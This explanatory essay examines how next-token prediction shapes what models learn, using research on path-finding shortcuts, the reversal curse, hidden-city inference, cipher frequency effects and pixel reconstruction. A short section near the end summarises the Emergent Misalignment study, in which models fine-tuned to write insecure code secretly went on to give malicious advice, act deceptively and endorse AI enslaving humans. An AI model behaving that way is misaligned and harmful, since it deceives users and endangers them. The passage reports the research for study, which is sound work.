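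During ordinary training, a network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it predicted those wrongly. This method, called *teacher forcing*, makes most of the answer trivial to predict.

| Token to predict | Easiest method when the earlier tokens are visible | Easiest method when they are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trace two connections back from the goal | Trace two connections back from the goal |
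| 8 | Find the connection that starts at 1 | Trace one connection back from the goal |
| 3 | Find the connection that starts at 8 | Copy the goal |

With the earlier tokens visible, only the first choice requires looking ahead. The network soon learns to predict all the other tokens with the simple lookup, and after that they don't help it learn to trace a path backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

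The first choice is hard to learn by itself because getting only some of the steps right doesn't improve the prediction. If a network had ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and one with four correct steps would predict the first node no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the search takes exponential time if every wrong step changes the answer completely. The proof explains the difficulty only if training is a blind search through separate operations, which real training may not be.

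Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers, one already pretrained on text, and a Mamba network on 200,000 graphs for each layout. The networks fit the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ paths, they found the correct path about $1/d$ of the time, no better than guessing. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this happened even with two paths of five nodes. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first node, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

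A common criticism of language models is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 87% of 200-token answers contain a mistake. This criticism assumes that the network predicts each token well, in which case a separate program might catch its mistakes and go back. In the path-finding task, the network fails at the first real prediction, so there is no good plan for such a program to recover.

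Training doesn't find the better network, even though the objective favors it. With two equally likely paths, guessing the first node adds an average of 0.69 to the loss on new graphs, and finding the right path would reduce this to zero. Unlike in the experiments with artificial languages, the better network would have a clearly lower loss on ordinary examples.

To remove the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier answer tokens with a meaningless symbol and trained the network to predict the whole path from the graph. As the table shows, this creates a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. In most settings, the networks couldn't even fit the training data. But on some of the easier graphs, they learned the task and solved new graphs too. On graphs with five paths, GPT-2 learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as expected if it was working backwards. Training networks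 to write the path in reverse worked much better, even though it kept ordinary next-token prediction with the earlier answer tokens visible.

### How fragile the failure is

Bachmann and Nagarajan speculate, without testing it, that the same problem could affect story-writing, where an author may need to settle the backstory before writing a conflict that appears earlier in the text. Frydenlund (2025) argues in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that the failure depends too much on details of the puzzle to justify such predictions.

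Frydenlund first confirmed it under somewhat easier conditions, with a fresh supply of graphs instead of a fixed training set. Small transformers still couldn't learn graphs of only nine nodes. Several small changes then made the task learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens during training;
- naming a random node on the correct path as the goal, instead of always naming the last one;
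- mixing paths of different lengths;
- training on certain branching trees and testing on the original graphs.

Only the first of these leaves the graphs and goals unchanged. The others add easier versions of the problem to the training data. If the goal is 8 instead of 3, for example, the network has to trace back only one connection to find the first node. All four keep next-token prediction. The last three also keep the earlier tokens visible, so the cheat is still possible, but the network now has simpler cases from which to learn the backward search.

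Frydenlund also had networks list the first and last nodes of every path before answering. The networks learned to list the first nodes but not to match them with the right last nodes, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Since listing these nodes involves no choice between paths, the difficulty seems to be following a chain of connections without writing it down, rather than planning itself.

These results refute the claim that next-token prediction can't learn this task at all, but none of the methods worked reliably as the graphs grew. The experiments used at most five paths of 15 nodes. Frydenlund concludes that the puzzle is a poor test for comparing new planning methods. Bachmann and Nagarajan's more modest point still holds. Training on a token that is easy to predict from the visible tokens may teach a model nothing about the harder process that produced that token.

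### Hiding the state between two actions

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) examines whether a network can learn a rule that holds throughout a world and use it to work out facts it has never seen. In one of the paper's worlds, "left" leads from each of 1,024 numbered states to another, and "right" always undoes "left", so if left leads from state 1 to state 2, right must lead from 2 back to 1. A network can't tell from the numbers which states are connected.

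The researchers withheld 5% of the transitions, choosing only ones that follow from the rule and the remaining transitions. They then trained networks on paths of two actions that never included a withheld transition. In *next-state training*, the network sees every earlier state and learns

$$p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\quad\text{and}\quad p(s_2\mid s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1)$$

where $s$ stands for a state and $a$ for an action. In *compositional training*, the paths and targets are the same, but the network doesn't see the state in between:

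$$p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\quad\text{and}\quad p(s_2\mid s_0,a_0,a_1)$$

When $s_1$ is visible, the network can find $s_2$ by looking up a single transition. It can store about 2,000 transitions as separate facts and predict every path without learning that right undoes left. When $s_1$ is hidden, the network has to combine two actions. A path such as "left, right" always leads back to the start, so a network that represents the actions as opposites can predict all such paths at once.

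After next-state training, a transformer predicted every familiar transition correctly but only 0.4% of the withheld ones, no better than chance. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training didn't help. After compositional training, transformers predicted at least 93% of the withheld transitions. Detkov and Thomson also tried worlds in which the order of two actions doesn't matter (commutativity), and worlds in which one action has the same effect as two others in sequence (composition). Averaged over these three kinds of world and four architectures, compositional training scored 96%. Next-state training stayed at chance in all three kinds of world, and succeeded only when two actions were identical.

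Both groups of networks were trained on the same paths and fitted them, so the difference must come from the information they had when making each prediction. This is strong evidence that an easy way to reach a low loss can keep a network from learning a rule that its data support. The networks' mistakes also support this conclusion. After next-state training, 64% of wrong answers were the state that a different action would have led to, although the training data contradicted this pattern almost everywhere.

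The result is limited evidence against next-token prediction in general, because some training data leave out the state. A network that learns to predict Othello transcripts or taxi routes has to keep track of the state itself, much as in compositional training. This may be partly why researchers found a representation of the board in Othello-GPT. It also suggests that the network might have learned less about how moves combine if the transcripts had printed the full board after each move.

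### Where the rules stop carrying over

Hiding the intermediate state didn't help with every rule. Compositional training failed in all *periodic* worlds, where repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start. It failed even with paths of eight actions, which are long enough to complete the cycle. Detkov and Thomson therefore rule out short paths as the cause, but they have no other explanation.

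The networks also had trouble when one inference depended on another. Suppose the order of "forward" and "right" makes no difference, and the network has seen that forward leads from 1 to 0, right leads from 0 to 2, and right leads from 1 to 3. Going forward from 3 must then lead to 2, because both routes from 1 have to end in the same place. This takes one round of inference, but it would take two if the network had never seen one of the three transitions and had to infer it first.

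A transformer trained on paths of two actions got 95% of one-round inferences right, 49% of two-round inferences, 15% of three-round inferences and 5% of four-round inferences, and it performed at chance on deeper ones. Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy on two-round inferences to 95%, and accuracy on the deepest inferences levelled off at roughly 20%. The network learned the inferences in order of depth, and rarely got one right before the shallower ones it depended on. It therefore seems to have extended its knowledge step by step during training rather than acquired a rule it could apply at any depth.

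Accuracy also rose with the number of examples. In a world where one action has the same effect as two others in sequence, accuracy on withheld transitions was 2% with 31 examples of the rule, 62% with 512, and 93% with 922. A person would probably have guessed the rule from 31 examples with no exceptions, but would also be more likely to be looking for one.

Detkov and Thomson repeated the experiment with images from a simulated 3D house. The network predicted what an agent would see after moving, and the withheld views could be worked out from rules such as "a step left undoes a step right". Hiding the intermediate image raised accuracy from 50% to 83% for opposite steps, and from 51% to 93% for pairs of steps that can be taken in either order. Shifting the pixels of the current image scored 41% and 44%, so the networks that saw every image had learned little more than how nearby views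 resemble each other.

### Changing the wording instead of the loss

Detkov and Thomson's last experiment used base language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They took relationships between people from Wikidata, an online database, and gave the people new names so that the models couldn't already know the answers. They then fine-tuned the models on sentences about 512 people, in one of two wordings:

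- "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera."
- "Dana's parent's parent is Vera."

Both groups also read the single facts, such as who Dana's parent is. The test covered relationships that the sentences had never stated in that form, for example, that Vera is Dana's grandparent, or that one person preceded another when the text included only the fact that the second succeeded the first.

| Wording | Predecessor and successor | Grandparent |
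|---|---|---|
| Names the person in between | about 1% | about 1% |
| Leaves the person out | 45% | 73% |

The 1% is an average over both tests. Every case used ordinary next-token prediction loss and only the wording changed, so the experiment doesn't compare next-token prediction with another objective. It shows that training with the same loss on the same facts can give very different results, depending on whether the words just before a name make that name easy to predict. The better wording even contains less information, because it leaves out a name.

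The grandparent score calls for some caution because both wordings link Dana to Vera in a single sentence. A model could learn that link and then only need to recognize that a parent's parent is a grandparent. In an abstract world with a similar rule, removing all paths that made such a link cut compositional training's accuracy on withheld transitions from 92% to 50%. That is still far above chance, and next-state training scored 0% with or without those paths.

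Neither wording taught the models to infer who a parent's child is from who the child's parent is, probably because parents can have several children, so the two relations aren't exact inverses. In an artificial family tree where every parent had one child, compositional training reached 99% accuracy. When each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, accuracy fell to 63%, and it was at most 3% once that chance reached 75%. Rewording therefore only partly fixes the reversal curse, the failure to infer one direction of a relation from the other.

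Ordinary writing uses both kinds of wording. A biography may spell out each generation of a family, while a novel mentions someone's grandmother and leaves the reader to work out whose mother she is. How well pretraining teaches rules of this kind may depend on how often writers skip steps.

### Predicting several tokens ahead

Instead of hiding earlier tokens, developers can make the network predict further into the future. In **multi-token prediction**, the network uses its activations after each token to predict the next $K$ tokens:

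$$L=-\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta^{(k)}(x_{t+k}\mid x_0,\dots,x_t)$$

With $K=1$, this is next-token prediction. After training, the network generates text one token at a time as usual. In the example with the two paths, a network that has just read the start, 4, would have to predict 1, 8 and 3 together. It can no longer get 8 by a simple lookup, because it hasn't seen the 1 yet.

Frydenlund tried several versions of this idea on the path-finding task. The most successful version trained the network to rank nodes. After node 4, it should score 1 above 8, 8 above 3, and all three above the nodes on other paths. With this training, the network could learn the task on small graphs, and it did better than when trained to predict the remaining nodes in no particular order. Like the other fixes, ranking became less reliable on larger graphs.

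Predicting further ahead can also introduce errors. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* with two paths that end in the same place, A → C → E and B → D → E. They trained a very simple network to predict two steps ahead. Because C and D both lead to E, training that strengthened the prediction of E after A also strengthened the step from A to D, which doesn't exist. On maps with 100 nodes, predicting four tokens instead of one roughly quadrupled the probability of certain impossible steps, from 0.000027 to 0.000104 on a random map. The total probability of legal steps fell from 99.5% to 98.5%. These changes are small, but the chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a route.

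Their remedy combines multi-token prediction with latent prediction. Let $h_t$ be the network's activations after token $t$, and let $\hat h_{t,k}$ be the activations from which it predicts the token $k$ steps ahead. They add the term

$$\sum_{k=2}^{K}\lVert\hat h_{t,k}-h_{t+k-1}\rVert^2$$

The network computes $h_{t+k-1}$ after reading the true tokens in between, so the term trains it to predict, before reading those tokens, the representation it will have afterwards. Another term pulls the prediction towards the network's vector for the target token. Latent prediction by itself can collapse to a constant, but here the network also has to predict tokens, which it couldn't do from a constant representation.

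Zhong and colleagues tested the methods on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan, using measures adapted from those of Vafa and colleagues.

| | Next token | Next eight tokens | Next eight tokens plus the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Probe finds the intersection | 92.6% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Compression | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Distinction: precision | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.285 |
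| Distinction: recall | 0.210 | 0.182 | 0.201 |
| Valid routes with 1% detours | 69.2% | 71.6% | 73.3% |

The probe's accuracy clearly improved, and the full method did somewhat better on detours and compression. But the compression and distinction scores each have a margin of error of about 0.01, and the largest change among them was a drop in distinction precision, which occurred with either form of multi-token prediction. The networks became more consistent about routes that lead to the same place, but also more likely to confuse routes that lead to different places. The random map showed a similar problem. Activations became more alike for different routes to the same position, as Zhong and colleagues intended, but the increase was even larger for different positions with the same destination.

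Changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the objective. Vafa and colleagues' network trained on random walks, with plain next-token prediction, completed about as many trips when detours were 75 times as common. No objective seems to have made up for the information missing from the shortest paths.

### Predicting the next representation

**Next-latent prediction** applies latent prediction to sequences by training a network to predict its own representation of the next item. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) argue in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* that a network can predict one step ahead perfectly and still predict the more distant future poorly. Their criticism concerns the common version that minimizes squared error.

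As with grey pixels in reconstruction, the best prediction under squared error is an average. Suppose a quantity changes according to $z_{t+1}=z_t^2+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. From $z_t=0$, the average next value is 0, and a network that has learned the one-step average correctly predicts this. If the network feeds its prediction back into itself, it predicts 0 again for the following step. But the correct average two steps ahead is 1, because the actual next value varies around 0 and its square averages 1.

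Wang and colleagues also trained a predictor on the process $x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+\epsilon$. It learned a coefficient of 0.9001, and its squared error rose from 1.0 at one step to 5.1 at sixteen. This is a weaker objection, since the extra error comes from unpredictable noise, and training the network to predict eight steps ahead didn't reduce that error. The example still shows that a low one-step error is weak evidence of accuracy over many steps. It also shows that a network that outputs a single point needs added noise to simulate the range of possible futures. A next-token predictor avoids this problem and the one with averages, because it outputs a probability for every token and can sample one before continuing.

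Their last example is a point moving in a circle, with only its horizontal position given to the network. The point can be at the same position while moving left or right, so one value isn't enough to predict the next. With one value as input, the network's squared error sixteen steps ahead was 0.778. With the last eight values, the error fell to 0.056, although the network was still trained to predict only one step ahead. In this case, the longer input was enough for the network to work out the state without a change to the loss.

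## How language models handle unstated facts and unfamiliar inputs

Detkov and Thomson found that base language models learn much more from some wordings of a family relationship than from others. A model can also learn a fact from a sentence but fail to use it when a question starts with the person or thing the sentence mentioned last.

### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned base versions of GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. The name always came first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first for others. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. A third group of celebrities appeared in both orders, in separate texts, so that the models could learn that such facts can be reversed. The table shows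 how often the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a model is less likely to reproduce a whole description exactly than a name.

A model might have learned something about the reverse direction without producing the right answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability a model gave the correct name after a description with the probability it gave a random name from the training set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 12 training runs on four sizes of GPT-3. Larger models, other training settings, a larger dataset and a switch to Llama-1 didn't help either.

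The researchers also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a famous actor's parent 79% of the time but, given those parents' names, could name the child only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because the researchers asked only about parents GPT-4 had already named, and its later training may have taught it to withhold information about private individuals. But base versions of Llama-1, which lack such training, showed a similar imbalance, so later training can't be the whole explanation.

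### Why the reverse order gets so little training

The loss accounts for much of this. When a text gives a name $A$ and then a description $B$, the loss is

$$L=-\log p(A)-\log p(\text{is }B\mid A)$$

The training loss on "A is B" doesn't depend on $p(A\mid B\text{ is})$, the probability of the name after the description. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" might change the network's activations for $A$ so that they carry information about $B$. Changing the activations for $B$ as well would make sense, but it wouldn't improve the prediction the network is being trained on.

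This doesn't completely excuse the failure, because people vary the order in which they state facts. If "A is B" occurs somewhere on the web, "B is A" is more likely to occur than "B is" followed by a random name. A model that had learned this regularity during pretraining would raise the probability of the reversed sentence after reading the original, but GPT-3 didn't.

One reason may be that many reversals in ordinary text teach a model little. Berglund and colleagues give the example of a passage that introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space, then begins the next sentence with "As the first woman in space" and repeats her name. Although the description comes before the name in the second sentence, a model can copy the name from the first without connecting it to the description. Similarly, visible intermediate states kept Detkov and Thomson's networks from learning rules.

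More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem because, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. If one mention in ten puts the description first, a fact with 50 mentions has a 99.5% chance of appearing in that order at least once, while a fact with two mentions has a 19% chance. They train on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact, so that "Daphne Barrington directed the film" also appears as "film the directed Daphne Barrington". The loss is still next-token prediction, but it now includes predictions in the missing direction. For the same amount of computation, models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks.

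Changing the training objective can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a language model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. On a reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in other ways, but a different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. The reversal curse is therefore a weakness of left-to-right prediction on text that states a fact in only one order, and transformers can avoid it.

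### A city known only by its distances

Models can sometimes reach a conclusion that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between well-known cities and places with names such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. One training example gave City 50337's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. All points at that distance from Sydney form a circle. The distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and the distance from a third city shows which of the two is Paris.

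The researchers used about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. To keep the model from relying on neighbouring places, they included only known cities at least 2,000 km away, and added noise to the distances. They asked what City 50337 was, without giving any distances in the prompt or letting the model write out its reasoning. Averaged over ten training runs and all five places, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. Both scores were well above a baseline that measured how often the model gave the same answers when asked about a different hidden city.

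The loss rewards this inference much more than it rewards reversing a fact. If the model represented City 50337 roughly as it represents Paris, what it had already learned about Paris would improve thousands of distance predictions at once, without the model having to store each distance separately. The researchers didn't look inside the model, so this explanation is a guess. It fits the model's performance on distant cities withheld from training, where its average error was 283 km. Distances to nearby cities were less accurate, although they should be easy for anyone who knows the place is Paris. The researchers suspect the model had trouble giving distances shorter than any in its training data.

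The direction of the questions also matters, because "City 50337" comes before the distance in training and before the answer in the test, so the model never has to recall the label from a description. Asking for the number of the hidden city in France would be a closer parallel to the reversal curse.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to a real reversal. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. It could then write a correct definition for most of them and often work out an input from an output, although the input had always come first in training. The researchers suggest that the model succeeded because it already knew how to invert functions. If it has learned that a function adds 14, it can subtract 14 from 20 to get 6 without having stored that pair in reverse. The link between "A Journey Through Time" and Daphne Barrington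 is arbitrary, so there is no such rule for getting from one to the other.

The models could also combine weak evidence from many examples. In one task, they learned to predict flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often gave the wrong answer when asked about the coin's bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers could use these probabilities alone to tell which coin a model had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

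Performance was much worse when the hidden fact had no name. In this version, each training text showed three inputs and their outputs from one of two functions, without saying which function it was or that there were two. The models identified the correct pair of functions more often than the baseline but were still usually wrong. A label such as "City 50337" may help by giving the model something to associate with its conclusion.

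The model in the city experiment was a chat model, so its ability to answer such questions may partly come from its chat training. The fine-tuning was next-token prediction on the answers, and no answer in the training data named the city. The result shows that next-token prediction can make a pretrained model combine evidence from separate documents. It doesn't show how often that happens in pretraining, where the clues to any one fact are scattered among a vast number of irrelevant documents.

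### Facts in the prompt and facts from training

Berglund and colleagues note that models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, systematically compared reversing facts in the prompt with reversing facts learned through fine-tuning, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on the celebrity sentences or put the whole training set in the prompt. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than three wrong ones. The model was almost always right with the sentences in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning.

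Guessing among four names would give 25%, so the fine-tuned model's near-zero score means it had learned something that misled it. Lampinen and colleagues found that it always preferred names that had followed a description during training, whatever the question. The score therefore reflects this preference as well as a failure to infer the reversed facts, and the same preference may affect other tests of the reversal curse.

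The reversal curse was weaker for facts that belonged to a larger body of knowledge. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. After training on these articles, the model could reverse some relations more often than chance. To give an example with real words, a model that has read "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to connect eagles with birds, even if only by association. Isolated facts about invented celebrities are an unusually hard case, and real knowledge is rarely that isolated. But both methods had trouble with categories that had only one fact in the training set.

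Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model draw inferences from the articles in its prompt, and added these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set improved its results considerably, in many cases beyond those it achieved with the articles in the prompt. Next-token prediction taught the conclusions well enough once they were written out. The model already had a procedure for reversing a fact, but ordinary training on the fact didn't apply it. A transformer's procedures work on the text in its prompt, and they can't use a fact stored in its parameters until something in the prompt brings it up.

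In *Connecting the Dots*, however, learning from the prompt did worse than fine-tuning. With up to 200 examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the hidden cities. To reverse a fact in the prompt, a model only has to find one sentence that contains both names, but to locate a city, it has to combine many noisy distances without writing anything down. Fine-tuning spreads that work over thousands of small updates. The researchers also made no special effort to improve the prompts, and GPT-4 did better in their preliminary tests, so the failure may be due more to GPT-3.5 than to a general limit of learning from prompts.

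### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Willison (2025) quotes the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, acted deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

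Training on insecure code can change a model's opinions about humanity, even though training on "A is B" doesn't teach it "B is A". One possible explanation is that a general tendency to harm the user would help the model predict every insecure program in the training set, just as the location of Paris helps it predict every distance. Karvonen's chess network encoded the skill of the players whose moves it predicted, and a language model may similarly encode what kind of author would write a text. But both models that showed the strongest effect had already been trained further after pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether a base model would generalize the same way.

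### A cipher and its likely answers

A model can also know a task in principle and still do badly when the particular input or answer is rare. A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. To decode it, one counts back:

$$\text{original}=(\text{coded}-k)\bmod 26$$

Here $k$ is the shift, and letters are numbered from A = 1 to Z = 26, with 0 also standing for Z. "Fgnl urer" is encoded with a shift of 13. Its first letter, F, is number 6. Subtracting 13 gives −7, and adding 26 gives 19, which is S. Decoding the other letters the same way gives "Stay here". With a shift of 2, the same message would be "Uvca jgtg". Anyone who can decode one of these can decode the other, and the smaller shift takes less counting.

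*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and only 2% with a shift of 2. Of all 25 possible shifts, it did reasonably well only on 1, 3 and 13, which are also the most common in a large sample of web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

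McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in other pairs of tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | Common version | Rarer version |
|---|---|---|
| Form a word from a list of words | From the first letters: 76% | From the second letters: 3% |
| Calculate a formula | $\frac95x+32$: 33% | $\frac75x+31$: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetically: 80% | In reverse: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending: 82% | Descending: 80% |

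The more common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The two rows on sorting help check whether GPT-4 simply has trouble with reversed orders. In web text, alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. If reversal alone were the problem, GPT-4 should have done worse on descending numbers too.

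The answer's probability also mattered. McCoy and colleagues took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less likely. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When the letters were shifted by 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Its mistakes often made the text more natural. For example, it changed the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

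They had predicted this from the training objective, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, $P(\text{input}\mid\text{answer})$ would be zero for every wrong answer, so it wouldn't matter how common the answer was. But suppose a model has learned it imperfectly and assigns this term 0.9 for the right answer and 0.01 for a wrong one. If the wrong answer is 1,000 times as common in text, the two products are in the ratio 0.9 to 10, and the right answer gets a probability of only 8%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave as if it did this calculation, not that models carry it out. The rule also explains why rare inputs did less harm than rare answers. GPT-4's accuracy at encoding sentences fell from 21% for likely inputs to 11%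 for unlikely ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

These scores are for models from 2023 and don't show how well current systems would do, since those can write a short program to decode any shift. McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and wanted to know which tasks were harder. They didn't claim that even the 2023 models were incapable of the rarer ones.

It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from next-token prediction. Any learner will do worse on tasks it has practised less, whatever its objective. The bias towards probable answers is more closely tied to next-token prediction, which trains a model to estimate how probable a text is. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both been trained further after pretraining. McCoy and colleagues left that stage out of their analysis because it is much shorter than pretraining. It is reasonable to assume that a shorter stage had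 less influence, but they did not test this. A cleaner experiment would give base models documents with several solved ciphers and measure how well they completed the next one.

### Addition with different rules

In Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting*,

 the tasks are familiar but one of the rules is different. The researchers asked models to add two-digit numbers in base 9, for example, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 48, one adds 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. One writes 4, carries 1, and adds 3, 4 and 1 to get 8. The answer is 84, where ordinary addition gives 83.

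The table shows GPT-4's accuracy. The worked examples in the last column also showed the steps.

| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

A model might fail at addition in another base because it ignores the instruction and adds in base 10. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked for the number that follows a given one, which requires knowing when to carry. GPT-4 got 90% of these right in base 9, so it was usually working in the correct base. When it answered directly, it did worse in bases 9 and 11 than in bases 8 and 16, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so these probably appear more often in training text.

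The circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 suggest why a model might add well in only one base. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 3 when the numbers end in 5 and 8 is right in base 10 but wrong in base 9. A model with many such rules would need a new set for each base, while one with a general procedure would only need to carry at a different number. But nobody has shown that GPT-4 adds the way Llama 3 does.

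Changing the rules also lowered GPT-4's scores on logic, chess, drawing and programming. In one test, it had to write programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. On problems where this makes a difference, its first-attempt success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. But GPT-4 usually did better than chance under the new rules, and models that were better at the ordinary tasks tended to be better at the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation coexist in these models. This seems right, because pure recitation would not explain why 16 examples raised accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%.

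These scores are also from 2023, and all the models had further training after pretraining. Wu and colleagues tried openly available models too, but could not interpret their answers because the models followed instructions too poorly. Most base models would have the same problem, which is one reason this kind of evidence is less informative about next-token prediction than the reversal curse experiments.

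### Whether frequency effects show a lack of understanding

People are sensitive to frequency too. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people found it harder to recall lists in reverse. Nobody concludes from this that people don't understand the order of the letters. Relying on what is probable is also sensible when the evidence is unclear, since someone who reads a smudged word as a common one will usually be right.

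Unlike smudged text, the letters in a shift cipher determine the answer completely, so a model that relies on probability there must be uncertain about its own decoding. People make such mistakes when they hurry, but they can slow down and check each letter. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse at base 9 under time pressure but could get it right with enough time. This is a plausible assumption, but they didn't test any people. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 improved when it worked step by step, but only to 38.6%.

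A drop in accuracy on rare cases is weak evidence that a model lacks a general procedure, since it may have one and apply it unreliably. Better evidence comes from how the errors change when the model gets more time or a few examples. If a model decodes a shift cipher correctly at every shift once it writes out each letter, its earlier errors were probably lapses in applying a rule it had. If it still succeeds only with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, it more likely learned those three separately.

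The reversal curse is harder to compare with human forgetfulness. Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people learn a fact well in one direction but do no better than chance in the other. Someone who has learned that Daphne Barrington directed a film may need a moment to recall her name when asked who directed it, but would usually recognize it in a list. GPT-3 assigned her name no higher probability than a random name when prompted with the film.

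## Pixel reconstruction and what image models learn from it

How well a language model learns a fact depends partly on how often the fact appears in its training text. An image model trained to reconstruct pixels is similarly biased toward the features that change the pixels most, which aren't always the most useful ones.

### Why squared error favours large features

Suppose that two independent numbers describe every picture in a collection. One is the brightness of the background, which has a variance of 9. The other is a cue to the animal in the picture, 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, which has a variance of 1. A linear autoencoder whose code has room for one number can keep either of them or a mixture. If the mixture lies at an angle $\theta$ between the background (0°) and the cue (90°), the expected squared error is the total variance minus the variance that the code retains:

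$$10-(9\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta)$$

Keeping the background leaves an error of 1, keeping the cue leaves an error of 9, and every mixture falls in between, so training keeps the background. The reconstructions preserve 90% of the variance, but the code contains no information about whether the picture shows a cat or a dog.

If the code has room for both numbers, the network can keep both, but it learns them at different speeds. In a single-layer linear network, each step of gradient descent closes a fraction of the remaining gap between a feature and its reconstruction, and this fraction is proportional to the feature's variance. If a step closes 90% of the gap for the background, it closes only 10% for the cue. After ten steps, the background's reconstruction is almost perfect, while 35% of the cue's gap remains.

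Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, looked for the same conflict in real photographs. They ranked the directions in which a dataset's pixels vary, from highest variance to lowest. Then they filtered the images to keep only the directions from one end of the ranking, and trained a classifier on what was left. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of 200 kinds of things, the top directions contained 90% of the pixel variance and gave an accuracy of 45%. The bottom directions contained only 20% of the variance but gave 55%. (The two sets overlap, which is why the shares add up to more than 100%.)

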